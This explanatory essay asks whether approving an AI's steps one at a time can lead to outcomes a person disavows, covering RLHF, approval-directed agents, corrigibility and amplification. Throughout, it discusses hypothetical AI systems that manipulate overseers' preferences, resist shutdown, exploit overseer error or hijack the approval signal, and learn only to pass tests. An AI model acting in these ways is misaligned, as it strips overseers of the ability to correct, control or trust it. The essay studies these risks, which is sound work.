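# Whether approving an AI's suggestions one by one can lead to outcomes a person would disavow

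## Approving steps and approving where they lead

Many methods for keeping AI systems in line with what people want rely on human approval. The system suggests a step, and a person, called the overseer, accepts or refuses it. The system then either carries on from there or learns from the answer. A natural worry about all such methods is that the overseer could accept every step in a series that leads to an outcome they would reject.

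This can happen in ordinary planning. Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to help arrange a retirement dinner for her father, who would like a quiet meal with the family. The assistant finds a good restaurant, but its only free room seats twenty-five. The family is only eight people, so the assistant suggests inviting his colleagues. It then suggests a set menu, which is cheaper for the larger group, then a short speech, and then a microphone for the speaker. Each suggestion is reasonable given what she has already approved, and she agrees to all of them. The result is a banquet, which she would have rejected if the assistant had proposed it at the start.

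### What each kind of approval asks of the overseer

The simplest kind of approval is a click. According to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, by the AI company Anthropic, its programming assistant Claude Code used to ask the user by default before running a command or changing a file. With this kind of prompt, the user approves or rejects a single action, often in the middle of other work, and is not asked to judge where the work as a whole is going.

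People seem to answer differently when they are asked to approve a whole plan rather than a single step. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents. Part of that gap arises because most commands are routine, while a plan is a draft that users can correct. The figures are consistent with people judging a whole more strictly than its parts, but they don't establish this, since nobody showed the same users the same work in both forms. In August 2026 Anthropic began to replace most of these permission prompts for Pro, Max and Team subscriptions with an automated check that allows safe actions and blocks risky ones.

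Approving an action can also require a lot of the person. *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, considers approval for consequential actions, such as making a large transaction or firing someone. The AI might first have to teach the person the relevant background, and perhaps quiz them to check that they understood it. Very few approvals in practice come close to this.

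Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) moves the approval from use to training. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt and an annotator picks the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a reward model, a second network that gives any answer a score, and then they adjust the language model so that it produces answers with higher scores. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual assumption that links scores to choices:

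$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts an even split between the two answers. If one answer scores 1 point higher, it predicts that the annotator picks that answer about 73% of the time, and if the lead is 2 points, about 88%. Because the prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, adding ten to both doesn't change it. An annotator who thinks both answers are poor can therefore make exactly the same choices as one who thinks both are excellent, so preferring one answer to the other is only a weak form of approval.

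Developers ask annotators only to compare answers because such comparisons are feasible to collect. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on the method, explains that nobody can write human preferences down as a precise function to optimise, so comparisons serve as a proxy. Choosing between two answers is also easier than composing a good one, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) points out. Language models can make the comparisons too, and *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) lists them among the sources of preference data. In the offline variant, which *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contrasts with an online one, developers work from a fixed set of comparisons, which doesn't change if annotators later change their minds.

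Paul Christiano, who was lead author on the 2017 paper behind much of this work on RLHF, has also proposed a more ambitious design, the approval-directed agent. He imagines an AI called Arthur and an overseer called Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate every available action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the one with the highest expected rating. "At length" might mean that Hugh understands the situation and has a few hours to settle on a number between 0 and 1. Hugh doesn't have to spend those hours, because Arthur predicts what he would answer.

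A goal-directed agent picks actions for the outcomes they produce. A goal-directed chess program plays the move that wins, whereas Arthur plays the move that Hugh would think good after studying the board. Arthur's decisions are therefore limited by his own understanding or Hugh's, whichever is less.

This arrangement saves Hugh time but relies heavily on his judgement, because his ratings have to reflect everything he cares about in the consequences. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. If Hugh instead gives a safe crossing 1, a collapse 0 and the long way round 0.995 (illustrative numbers), Arthur takes the long way round, because 0.995 is higher than the 0.99 he expects for driving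 across.

The approval-directed agent does take account of where its steps lead, as far as Hugh would foresee in a few hours of thought. If Hugh foresaw the banquet, he would rate the large room lower. Christiano also expects mistakes to be recoverable, since Hugh can approve of fixing them. The worry about sequences therefore depends on what happens when problems lie further ahead than Hugh would look, or when Hugh himself has changed by the time they arrive.

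### States, steps and the reachable set

A small model makes the worry precise. Let a state be a pair $s = (w, h)$, where $w$ is the world and $h$ is the person: her beliefs, her wants, her mood, anything that bears on what she would approve. A step $a$ turns $(w, h)$ into a new pair $(w', h')$. The step is allowed at $s$ if the person, as she is in $s$, approves it. The reachable set from a starting state $s_0$ is everything that allowed steps lead to:

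$$R(s_0) = \{\, s_n : s_0 \xrightarrow{a_1} s_1 \xrightarrow{a_2} \cdots \xrightarrow{a_n} s_n,\ \text{each } a_{i+1} \text{ allowed at } s_i \,\}$$

with $s_0$ itself included as the case of no steps at all. Write $D$ for the outcomes that the person disavows. Then there are two things to ask: whether $R(s_0)$ and $D$ overlap, and if so, how much of $R(s_0)$ lies in $D$.

Both halves of the state can change. In the dinner case, the guest list grows, and that change in $w$ makes a set menu sensible. But $h$ may change as well. By the third week, the daughter may have come to think of the evening as an event, and a quiet meal would now disappoint her. She may therefore approve the microphone with different preferences from those she had when she asked for help.

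In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) use a richer model of the same kind. They start with the standard mathematical description of sequential decisions and let the reward function, the person's way of evaluating what happens, change along with everything else. Each reward function belongs to a cognitive state $\theta$, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) separate beliefs from preferences and add a variable for presentation, meaning how the AI frames its options and elicits answers. A person may approve a suggestion under one wording and reject it under another, so the simple model has to count the two wordings as different steps.

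Carroll and colleagues call a cognitive state reachable if some behaviour of the AI would bring it about, whether or not the person agrees along the way. Requiring agreement at each step can rule out many of these states, as their own example shows. An AI can turn a man named Bob into a believer in conspiracy theories by exposing him to them. Bob rates the exposure at −100 at first, and at +100 once he is a believer. Over three rounds or more, an AI that adds up Bob's ratings as they come in does best by converting him, because it loses 100 in the first round and gains 100 in every later one. But an AI that needs Bob's consent to each step can't get started, because Bob refuses the first exposure.

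So the believer lies outside $R(s_0)$, at least if conversion takes a single jump. Adding gentler steps in between may change this. Bob might happily accept a documentary about a real cover-up, which leaves him a little readier for a more speculative one. Whether there are enough such steps, and whether each really moves him, depends on Bob and the documentaries, and can't be derived from the algebra.

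The rule for approval also affects how many paths are possible. If a click is enough to allow a step, many different steps may be allowed at the same state, and the paths branch. Arthur takes only the action with the highest expected rating, so, ties and chance aside, only one path leads out of each starting point. That path then depends mostly on which actions are on the list he chooses from. RLHF fits the model more loosely because the annotators gave their approval earlier, usually to somebody else's conversation. "Allowed" then has to mean something like "what the trained model produces because annotators preferred answers of this sort".

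### A bad path, a drift along it, and a push

People arguing about approval tend to shift between three different claims: that a series of approved steps could lead to an outcome the overseer would disavow, that suggestions made with no destination in mind would lead there, and that an AI would steer the overseer there.

The existence claim concerns only $R(s_0)$. One example proves it, but proving it gives very little information about how often anyone would reach a bad ending. Suppose a bad path is twelve steps long, and at each step the assistant has ten suggestions that the overseer would accept, only one of which stays on the path. An assistant that picks among the ten at random follows the path to the end once in a trillion runs. If nine of the ten suggestions lead toward a bad ending at each step, it reaches one in more than a quarter of runs. Both cases satisfy the existence claim.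 Supporting the claim about undirected suggestions requires frequencies, or at least some reason to think that bad endings are common.

Steering means choosing suggestions in order to bring the overseer to a particular end. An AI that can search ahead can steer along a one-in-a-trillion path, provided that it can find it. But it needs something to steer towards, either an aim of its own or an end that its training rewarded. The forum post *Unconditional corrigibility is dangerous* makes a strong version of the steering claim, that an AI which must obey its principal and understands the principal's psychology will shape the principal's wishes until the orders match what it would have done anyway. This assumes that the AI already has a course it prefers, which obedience alone doesn't supply. The post is also about obedience in a narrow sense. Christiano uses "corrigibility" more broadly, for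 a disposition to keep the overseer informed, in control and able to correct the AI, and an AI that shaped its own orders would not have it.

Carroll and colleagues make much the same distinctions in their formal definitions. They define influence separately from reachability. An AI influences a person if the person's reward function evolves differently from how it would have evolved had the AI done nothing, whether or not anyone intended the change. An objective creates an incentive for influence only if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences the person. An assistant can therefore change what people value even if its training never rewarded it for doing so. This means that value drift, a change in a person's values that they did not choose and might not endorse, can happen without anyone trying to cause it.

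### Disavowed from where?

Which outcomes belong to $D$ depends on when the person is asked. In another case from Carroll and colleagues' paper, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries works better than nagging her about vegetables. She ends up regularly eating badly, without guilt. Alice would have found this outcome horrifying beforehand, but afterwards she is content with it and endorses the assistant's influence on her.

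A person can disavow an outcome from the standpoint they held before the steps, the one they hold after them, or that of ideal reflection. On ideal reflection, Alice would judge the outcome with full information, time to think and a clear view of how the assistant had changed her, and her verdict may differ from those she would give from the other two standpoints. In the formal model, choosing a standpoint means choosing which reward function scores the whole history: the initial one, the final one, or a "privileged" one that somebody has picked out as correct. Ideal reflection is an obvious candidate for the privileged one.

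The term "reflective endorsement" can mislead here. Kanwal and Tran define it as a person's support for what happened, judged by her preferences at the end. This is the same as the standpoint of afterwards, and contented Alice would probably pass the test, although their framework adds other constraints, including limits on manipulation. She might not pass a stricter test, which requires that a person still approve after informed consideration of both the outcome and how she came to approve it.

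People disagree about which standpoint has authority, and the choice affects the count even when they agree on the facts. The daughter who would have refused a banquet on the first day may look through the photographs a week later and be glad she held one. The reachable set is the same on both days, but the banquet is in $D$ only on the first.

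## The case that approval corrects itself

Paul Christiano thinks that an AI that acts on its overseer's approval has some built-in protection against bad sequences of actions. People generally don't want an AI to lie to them, secretly try to change their opinions or ignore the off switch. An AI that picks actions they would approve of has to consider these preferences as well as their preferences about dinners and restaurants. In *Corrigibility* (2017), he concludes that such an AI will be corrigible if its overseer wants it to be, and that small mistakes in its idea of what the overseer wants will tend to shrink over time.

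### Predicting the objection

Most agents with a fixed goal have a reason to keep that goal. A reference entry on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Corrigibility*, gives the example of an agent that collects stamps. If its owners changed it to collect bottle caps, the future would contain fewer stamps, so its present goal gives it a reason to resist the change. An approval-directed agent has no goal of this kind to protect. It shuts down when the overseer presses the button because the overseer would want it to.

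Christiano treats manipulation in the same way. Suppose the assistant arranging the retirement dinner has worked out that inviting the colleagues would eventually lead the daughter to accept a banquet she would refuse today, and considers suggesting the invitation for that reason. It already knows she would refuse the banquet, so it needs to know little more to predict that she would object to being led there. An agent that considers an action because it is manipulative should therefore need only a crude model of the person to predict the objection.

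Eliezer Yudkowsky, who brought the concept of corrigibility into AI safety, has suggested that this prediction only looks easy to humans. Christiano replies that it is easier to read a description of a plan and judge whether it misleads somebody than to invent a plan that would mislead them, so a system clever enough to deceive people should also be able to tell that they would mind. He expects these predictions to improve as systems become more capable, and developers to see plenty of evidence about them early on. But he limits the claim to situations like those in training. For other situations, he relies mainly on adversarial training, in which developers search for cases that the system gets wrong and train it on them.

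The argument is most convincing for blatant manipulation. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes points out that people's goals are unsettled and open to influence, which makes it very hard to state a principled difference between advising and manipulating. The argument also works only against steering. In the original dinner example, the assistant's suggestions had no manipulative motive for the daughter to object to.

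### Which version of the overseer gives the rating

Demski (2018), in *Stable Pointers to Value II*, reaches a similar conclusion from the structure of the agent. He starts from wireheading, the failure in which an agent that maximises a reward signal takes over whatever produces the signal. Designers can remove the incentive for this by building what Demski calls an observation-utility agent, which scores its plans with its current utility function. A plan to rewrite that function so that it always gives the maximum then scores poorly, because the rewrite achieves nothing according to the current function.

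If the utility function is "whatever the human likes", however, the agent can still score well by changing what the human likes. Demski calls this the hard problem of wireheading and describes approval-directed agents as a way around it. An observation-utility agent evaluates plans with its current utility function, whereas an approval-directed agent relies on the human's evaluation. An overseer who has not yet been brainwashed would give a low rating to a plan to brainwash them, so the agent doesn't choose it.

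In symbols, let $A_h(a)$ be the rating that an overseer in condition $h$ gives to action $a$, and let $h_a$ be the condition that the action leaves them in. An agent that seeks high ratings after the fact and an approval-directed agent then choose as follows:

$$a_{\text{after}} = \arg\max_a A_{h_a}(a) \qquad\qquad a_{\text{now}} = \arg\max_a A_h(a)$$

Suppose the daughter would rate being talked into wanting a banquet 0.1 now and 0.9 once it had worked, but would rate the suggestion of a smaller restaurant 0.6 at either time. The agent that seeks later ratings talks her into the banquet, and the approval-directed agent suggests the restaurant.

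This protects the overseer only within each choice, since an accepted step may change the person who rates the next one. An AI that had planned the whole series would have to take into account the overseer's initial opinion of that plan. Without such a plan, the overseer has nothing to reject at the start unless they can foresee the trouble themselves.

Using the present overseer also doesn't stop an AI from fooling them while they decide on a rating. Christiano himself has worried about this, imagining a system that takes most actions without review, while the overseer checks a small fraction of them in advance. The system always picks the action that the overseer would rate highest if they checked it. Approval is a proxy for good consequences, and the two are most likely to diverge at the extremes. Searching for the highest-rated action may therefore turn up one that the overseer misunderstands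 as impossibly good. The action may come with an argument that persuades by exploiting human error. In an especially extreme case, merely looking at the action may compromise the overseer's computer and hand over control of the approval signal.

Christiano still thought that this probably didn't rule the approach out. He had no credible concrete scenario in which maximising approval was especially harmful, though he would have been more comfortable with systems that didn't use their ingenuity to exploit their users. His biggest question was whether approval could organise a system's internal behaviour. If it could, the system wouldn't start looking for an exploit, because the overseer would disapprove of the search itself. If approval only selects among finished proposals, the worry remains, because some other process has to generate those proposals and nothing keeps exploits out of them.

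### Asking the AI what it is trying to achieve

All this assumes that an overseer could recognise manipulation. Armstrong (2018) doubts this in *The limits of corrigibility*. He compares a corrigible AI to a valet whose employer, an ageing billionaire, asks for the family photo albums to help him decide how to divide his money among his grandnephews. The billionaire won't get through all the albums, so the valet can favour one grandnephew by putting the right photos on top. A rule could forbid that trick, but no list of forbidden tricks is complete if an AI can convince anyone of anything in a gentle and enjoyable hour of conversation. Armstrong concludes that corrigibility has to depend on outcomes, meaning what the person ends up doing, believing and valuing, compared with some idealised version of these.

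In the comments, Christiano proposed a test of the AI's aims instead. During the conversation, the user asks the AI what it is trying to achieve. If it says it is trying to get him to believe X, he replies that he doesn't want it to influence his beliefs in ways he doesn't currently endorse, and a corrigible AI changes course. If it lies, he asks related questions until he notices an inconsistency. An AI could avoid detection only by inventing an elaborate set of consistent lies. Christiano hopes that a series of such tests would separate an AI that is behaving corrigibly from one that is working hard to undermine the user's understanding, with no unclear cases in between.

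Armstrong thought this was better than other versions of corrigibility he had seen, but objected that it is trivial to mislead people with the truth. If asked about its aim, the AI could truthfully reply that it was enabling the billionaire to write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified. The dinner assistant is a harder case for the test because it has nothing to hide. At each point it was trying to fill a room or save money, and it could truthfully tell the daughter so however much she questioned it, but she would still get the banquet.

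Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied to Armstrong that corrigibility in Christiano's sense also concerns the motives behind an AI's actions, so outcomes alone can't show whether an AI is corrigible. He uses another of Armstrong's cases, in which the billionaire wants to give to charity, has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks for guidance. Suppose the AI persuades him to focus on administrative costs. The AI is corrigible if it does this because it has noticed that he is very frugal, but not if it does this because it finds such charities easier to evaluate. The conversation and the donation could be identical in both cases. Ideally, Shah adds, the AI would tell the billionaire about every way it sees of convincing him and ask which of them he would endorse. He grants that nobody has a good definition of an AI's motivation or a good test for bad motives,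 but he thinks the problem is tractable.

If Shah is right, a corrigible AI could still lead someone through approved steps to an outcome they disavow. Corrigibility removes one cause of such outcomes, an AI that aims for them. Christiano doesn't claim more than this. He wants an AI that tries to help people in the way they want to be helped, and he doesn't hope for one that eliminates the possibility of moral error.

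### The basin of attraction

Christiano's other conclusion is that a corrigible AI that partly misunderstands its overseer would try to correct the misunderstanding. An agent generally prefers to build successors that share its own preferences, so if it starts with a distorted version of the overseer's preferences, it passes the distortion on, and its successors may distort them further. A corrigible agent instead prefers successors that share the overseer's preferences. It may know these only approximately, but it knows that the overseer would want the approximation to improve.

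Agents that start with different errors should therefore all move towards the same place. Christiano calls the region from which this happens a basin of attraction. He pictures a series of AI systems that design their own successors as walking along the bottom of a ravine, where a small step to one side leads back to the middle. On the pessimistic view, he writes, they are crossing a balance beam, and any slip is fatal.

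He gives no formal version, but a simple one shows what the claim requires. Let $e_n$ be the gap between the AI's idea of the overseer's preferences and the real ones after $n$ rounds of correction, and suppose that

$$e_{n+1} = k\,e_n$$

If $k$ is two thirds, a gap of 10% shrinks to less than 0.2% in ten rounds. If $k$ is 1.1, the same gap grows to about 26%. The basin claim is that $k$ is below 1 for a wide range of starting errors. But only the gap between AI and overseer has to close, and it can close while the overseer's own preferences change. This is why Wei Dai, a regular critic of Christiano's proposals, objected that the basin itself moves.

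Not every agent that defers to people is in the basin. An agent might defer only because it has concluded that deferring serves its long-term values, which it believes the overseer shares. Christiano argues that if their values differ slightly, the agent and overseer become adversaries. Uncertainty about what people want doesn't reliably prevent this. The LessWrong entry describes an agent that wants to make people happy and is sure that either a certain opiate or a certain stimulant would make them happiest. When people resist the opiate, it concludes that the stimulant is the right one and gives them that. It would still resist being turned off, because neither of its hypotheses allows for people wanting no drugs at all.

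The basin matters to Christiano mainly because of iterated amplification, his plan for overseeing systems that are more capable than people. A person works with several copies of an AI to answer questions that neither could answer alone. Developers then train a new AI to do what this team does, and repeat the process with the new AI. The values of these compound systems might drift as they grow, but Christiano argues that a system will keep trying to notice and correct the drift unless it is large enough to destroy the system's corrigibility. By induction, if the first system is corrigible and every corrigible system produces a corrigible successor, they all are. Developers would then need to watch for discrete failures, but not worry about every slight error. However, the risk of a discrete failure grows with each round. If each round had a 99% chance of preserving corrigibility, it would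 survive fifty rounds only about 60% of the time.

Christiano calls this account a simplification and grants that some small changes to a mind would stop it from moving back towards corrigibility. He gives about even odds that there is a clean concept of corrigibility that people can state in advance and that is important for analysing AI systems. Dai raises a further doubt in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022). If an AI with roughly human values would also move towards the right ones, the argument gives no special reason to aim for corrigibility rather than teach an AI human values directly. He leaves open whether such an AI would move towards the right values.

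In the most detailed recent criticism, *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Jeremy Gillen questions whether anyone would notice the errors that need correcting. He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake but have to promise that the ship will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. Lake tests expose leaks and drag, which the builders fix quickly. But no lake test strains the hull as a storm would, so the builders also need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Gillen thinks AI developers have no such theory. They test systems that have little control over their situation and have not yet thought much about improving themselves, whereas later systems will have run research projects and redesigned parts of themselves. When bad behaviour appears in a test, developers can train it away, but they can't tell whether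 they removed the cause or only taught the system to pass.

The AI could help by reporting its own flaws, as the basin argument expects. Gillen replies that before the conditions change, the AI is in much the same position as the researchers and can only speculate about what will go wrong. Afterwards, it may no longer want to help. A reader asked him why the AI couldn't run into problems gradually and flag them as it goes. Gillen agreed that this could happen in some cases, for example as the AI slowly realises how little its overseer knows, but thought that most such changes would be sudden, just as a person notices all at once that they have a habit they don't endorse. Another comment was that people often lose their religion in stages. Gillen considers this route "near guaranteed to fail", but he reached this view by imagining possible designs and estimating how many hidden faults could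 survive testing, which he admits is hard to do without bias. His argument is a good reason to doubt that $k$ stays below 1 under new conditions, though it doesn't show how often $k$ would rise above 1.

Part of the disagreement arises because "corrigibility" has several meanings. *Some subtypes of taskishness / corrigibility* (2026), by the forum author Tetraspace, separates five and places Christiano's basin under "deep corrigibility", in which an AI acts as if it were incomplete and in need of correction. If such an AI found code in itself that would fill the universe with paperclips, it would repair the code or shut down. It would do the same if the code would create a thriving utopia, because nobody had asked it for one. Tetraspace separately lists an AI that defers because it understands that people want it to.

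Christiano's argument seems to draw on both meanings. His agent defers because its overseer wants it to, like the second kind of AI, but the basin is supposed to hold even when the agent has misunderstood much of what the overseer wants. It can hold only if the agent understands that the overseer wants to be able to correct it. Christiano thinks this wish is one of the easiest things to learn about a person, so the basin argument depends on his earlier argument about easy predictions.

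### Approval as a kind of pride

In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes (2026) tries to keep the approval idea without amplification. IDA is iterated distillation and amplification, Christiano's method, which Byrnes thinks would never produce systems powerful enough to matter much to the dangers of superintelligence. He works instead on AI that would learn and plan roughly as a human brain does, and he thinks something like Demski's arrangement already exists within people.

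In Byrnes's example, Alex takes pride in being honest and greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty. (Christiano's overseer is also called Hugh.) Alex wants Hugh's approval, and he could win it later by tricking Hugh into thinking him honest. But as soon as Alex thinks of this plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it, so he drops it. The imagined Hugh judges plans before Alex acts on them, just as the present overseer does in Demski's scheme. This is evidence that a generally intelligent mind can work this way, but it doesn't show that the arrangement is reliable. Byrnes accepts that Alex might go through with the trick if other motives outweighed his pride.

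Byrnes borrows two unsolved problems from Demski. One is that the AI needs a learned stand-in for the overseer. A person in daily life considers several plans a second, and useful AI work would probably require billions or trillions of evaluations of plans that exist only in the AI's own inscrutable terms. No real overseer could make those evaluations, so it matters a great deal what happens when the stand-in and the real person disagree.

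Demski gives an example of how a stand-in could go wrong without anyone noticing. Suppose people teach an AI what building a bridge is by labelling examples. The hypothesis that "building a bridge" means "whatever these people labelled as building a bridge" will always fit the labels at least as well as the intended meaning, and no further label can rule it out. A model of approval that learns from recorded approvals seems open to the same mistake. Demski suggests that, as well as labelling examples, people could judge the AI's hypotheses, for instance by classifying cases in imaginary worlds where nobody is labelling anything. This would require explaining the AI's models in terms people understand, which is a large problem in its own right.

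Gillen lists some ways an imagined overseer can fail as the AI imagining it becomes more capable. If the imagined overseer stays crude, the AI can easily make excuses to it and win arguments against it. If the AI consults the overseer only when the overseer would know more, the overseer eventually stops mattering. And if the AI imagines the overseer in enough detail to know their blind spots, it can avoid whatever they would notice and still pursue things they would reject on reflection. A commenter on Byrnes's post made the related point that if imagined approval diverges from what is actually good, no feedback loop corrects it. This is a serious gap in a case for self-correction, since only real overseers can at least be surprised by results and change their ratings.

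The other problem is the overseer's limited competence. Byrnes imagines an AI that is trying to invent advanced nanotechnology and considers "exploring metastable covalent plasma flux resonances". The phrase means nothing to the overseer, so a faithful imitation of the overseer can't judge whether the idea is worth pursuing. Demski had asked how approval-directed systems could compete with systems that plan ahead. Christiano hoped that amplification would help with both problems, partly by giving the AI a more capable overseer. Byrnes rejected amplification, and he wrote in March 2026 that he didn't know whether there was another solution.

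He returned to the analogy in July in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), which includes a dialogue between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist suspects that honesty depends on some chance of getting caught. When Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he imagines being found out and feeling ashamed, but a superintelligence could devise lies that nobody would ever discover. If it wanted people's actual admiration, brainwashing them would be the surest way to get it. The optimist answers that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and that this gives them no reason to brainwash the cartoon character, since it doesn't exist.

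The pessimist then argues that pride of this kind needs occasional contact with real people, because both isolation and unchecked power tend to make people think and behave badly. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew as a counterexample, since he held great power for three decades and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. The optimist also hopes that whatever makes this contact necessary in humans is a setting that designers could change in an AI, but the pessimist doubts it.

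## The case that approval gives no fixed standard

Christiano's basin argument holds only if the overseer has preferences that an AI can get closer to. Stuart Armstrong doubts that people's preferences are definite enough for this. Wei Dai adds that an AI can change them while trying to learn them. If either is right, a person's approval can't serve as a fixed standard for a long series of steps, because the steps help determine what the person approves.

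### The valet's choices

Armstrong starts with the billionaire's will because the right behaviour seems clear in that case. Putting one grandnephew's best photos on top is plainly manipulative. A good valet would bring a representative selection or, better, ask what the billionaire wants to base his decision on and choose photos accordingly.

Suppose the billionaire answers that he cares only whether his grandnephews were kind and considerate. The valet knows that the billionaire also values flattery and would admit this after gentle coaxing. Coaxing him may change who inherits, but saying nothing leaves the will based on an incomplete account of what he cares about. The valet can't let the billionaire choose between these options, since raising the subject is already a form of coaxing.

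Or suppose the billionaire is going senile and wants to decide as he would have in his prime. He underestimates how much he has declined and is badly wrong about what he used to be like. The valet could defer to the billionaire as he is, as he was, or as he believes he was, and each version might write a different will.

The charity case leaves even more to the valet's discretion, because the billionaire's ideas about charities are vague. The valet could introduce him to effective altruism, dwell on administrative costs, tell him moving stories, or talk mainly about health or animals. Each approach fits the billionaire's present values, including his ideas about how to make up his mind, but they could lead to different donations and leave him with different values. The valet can't just say nothing, because the billionaire has asked to be taught.

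Armstrong's premise is that human preferences are underdefined, contradictory and manipulable. If the valet knew the billionaire's true preferences, being corrigible would mean respecting them and not leading the billionaire away from them. Without that knowledge, the valet has no standard for telling guidance from manipulation. Armstrong concludes that strong corrigibility requires working out human values first, and that this matters more as an AI's decisions become more powerful and longer-term. An AI that had worked them out could act on them directly, so corrigibility would add little. He still supports weaker safeguards as a temporary aid.

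Armstrong allows that the AI might not need a complete answer, and could instead identify a range of acceptable outcomes and aim for one of them. He thinks identifying the range would still take almost all the work of finding a complete answer, but the concession seems to weaken his conclusion considerably. If the billionaire's ideas leave five charities equally acceptable, a valet who steers him to any of the five has influenced him without leading him to an outcome he would disavow. Ruling out terrible charities probably takes much less knowledge than finding the best one, and solicitors help people write wills without a theory of value. But a solicitor has limited powers of persuasion and the client can ask somebody else, whereas Armstrong is worried about an AI that could talk the client into anything.

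Christiano agreed in the comments that nobody had defined corrigibility precisely or found a training method that would ensure it. He didn't accept that its definition must refer to long-term outcomes. Besides asking what the AI is trying to achieve, he suggested asking how an idealised process of deliberation would judge its actions. Judging actions is easier than judging a whole future, but this approach brings back an idealised standard, which approval was supposed to make unnecessary.

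### Amplification and the overseer's advisers

Iterated amplification makes the valet's position much more common, because the overseer comes to depend on AI advisers for nearly everything. In symbols, with a human $H$ and a simple first agent $A_0$, each round builds a new agent from the last:

$$A_{n+1} = \mathrm{Distil}\big(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A_n)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A_n)$ is the team of $H$ and many copies of $A_n$, and $\mathrm{Distil}$ is the training that turns the team into a single faster agent. A human therefore works in every round, but each copy of a later agent can do roughly what a whole team did in the previous round.

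In an earlier critique, *Problems with Amplification/Distillation* (2018), Armstrong compares the human in a late round to a king with all-seeing ministers. Suppose the team has to set a long-term policy. $H$ can't read all the evidence or predict the effects, so the agents write the summaries and make the forecasts. They can push $H$ towards almost any decision without lying. A minister can truthfully tell the king that a dam would power a million homes and that it would flood forty villages, but the king's decision may depend on which he hears first, and an instruction to be accurate and informative doesn't determine the order.

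The ministers don't have to conspire if they can sway $H$ and all share a bias or preference. Copies of one agent are likely to have the same biases. Armstrong suspects that a neutral summary may not exist, because every way of presenting the facts changes what $H$ prefers.

$H$ also has to resolve contradictions in their values as decisions come up, and may do it haphazardly. A value can disappear because $H$ chose not to endorse it, as a religious fanatic might do with doubt, or because $H$ didn't think of it when it mattered.

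Repeated selection could make the agents more persuasive even if nobody wanted this. Armstrong imagines that $H$ asks several copies for a plan and stops the others as soon as one produces a plan that $H$ likes. Distillation then favours whatever produces acceptable plans fastest. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of an agent's plans exploit weaknesses in $H$'s judgement, and that $H$ accepts 90% of these but only 30% of the honest ones. If each new agent learns only from the plans accepted in the previous round, the share of manipulative plans grows to about 3% after one round, 45% after four and 71% after five. By then, the agents that $H$ uses to check for corruption are themselves corrupted. Screening agents for signs of corruption may not help, since a corrupt agent may be able to avoid showing such signs more easily than an honest one.

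The human can also cause the problem. Armstrong imagines himself as $H$ in an early round, distrusting whoever will make the decisions in later rounds. Perhaps with good intentions, he might use his agents to find wording that would sway those people, and distillation would build this skill into the next agent.

Armstrong thinks developers could easily patch both faults. But he found them after only a short time, and he thinks patching a system until nobody can think of another fault is a disastrous way to make it safe. One reader, who worked with a research group developing the method, replied that it divides a problem into many small tasks that people can understand and inspect to see where something went wrong, although distillation would make inspection messier.

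The underlying trouble, according to Armstrong, is that the procedure has no clear destination. Imperfect local criteria define each step, so the series as a whole is a random walk through possible minds. A small change to the earlier formula for the basin shows what is at stake. Let $e_n$ now be how far the system has moved from what $H$ originally wanted, and add a random error $\varepsilon_n$ with a typical size of 1 in each round:

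$$e_{n+1} = k\,e_n + \varepsilon_n$$

If $k$ is 1, nothing pulls the system back, and after a hundred rounds it has typically moved about 10 away. If $k$ is two thirds, the typical distance levels off at about 1.3, however many rounds follow. Armstrong is in effect claiming that $k$ is close to 1 wherever $H$ has no clear preferences, because nobody would recognise a movement there as a mistake. Where $H$ has clear preferences, such as not wanting to die, his argument gives much less reason to expect drift.

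### Trusting the last system because of the first

Christiano's induction from a trustworthy first system to a trustworthy last one is meant to keep later systems from drifting away from what the person wants. Armstrong objects that a system may behave well only because it lacks power or hasn't considered certain options. In *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, he gives the example of a spam filter that is aligned with people's interests as long as it can't influence which messages they send or receive. So showing that a successor is safe with the old system's tasks and options doesn't show that it is safe with its own.

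A reader of Armstrong's objection illustrated it with a system that runs on one watt and needs ten times as much power after every round of self-improvement. Nobody would have reason to complain for several rounds, but after ten the system would need ten gigawatts, about the output of ten large nuclear reactors.

Christiano told Armstrong that he meant something stronger by alignment. An aligned system doesn't take unaligned actions, and it also assesses more advanced systems in a way that preserves alignment, including those systems' own disposition to preserve it. The induction is valid under this definition, but the difficulty moves to the start, where the human has to establish that $A_0$ will assess its successor properly, that the successor will do the same for the next system, and so on.

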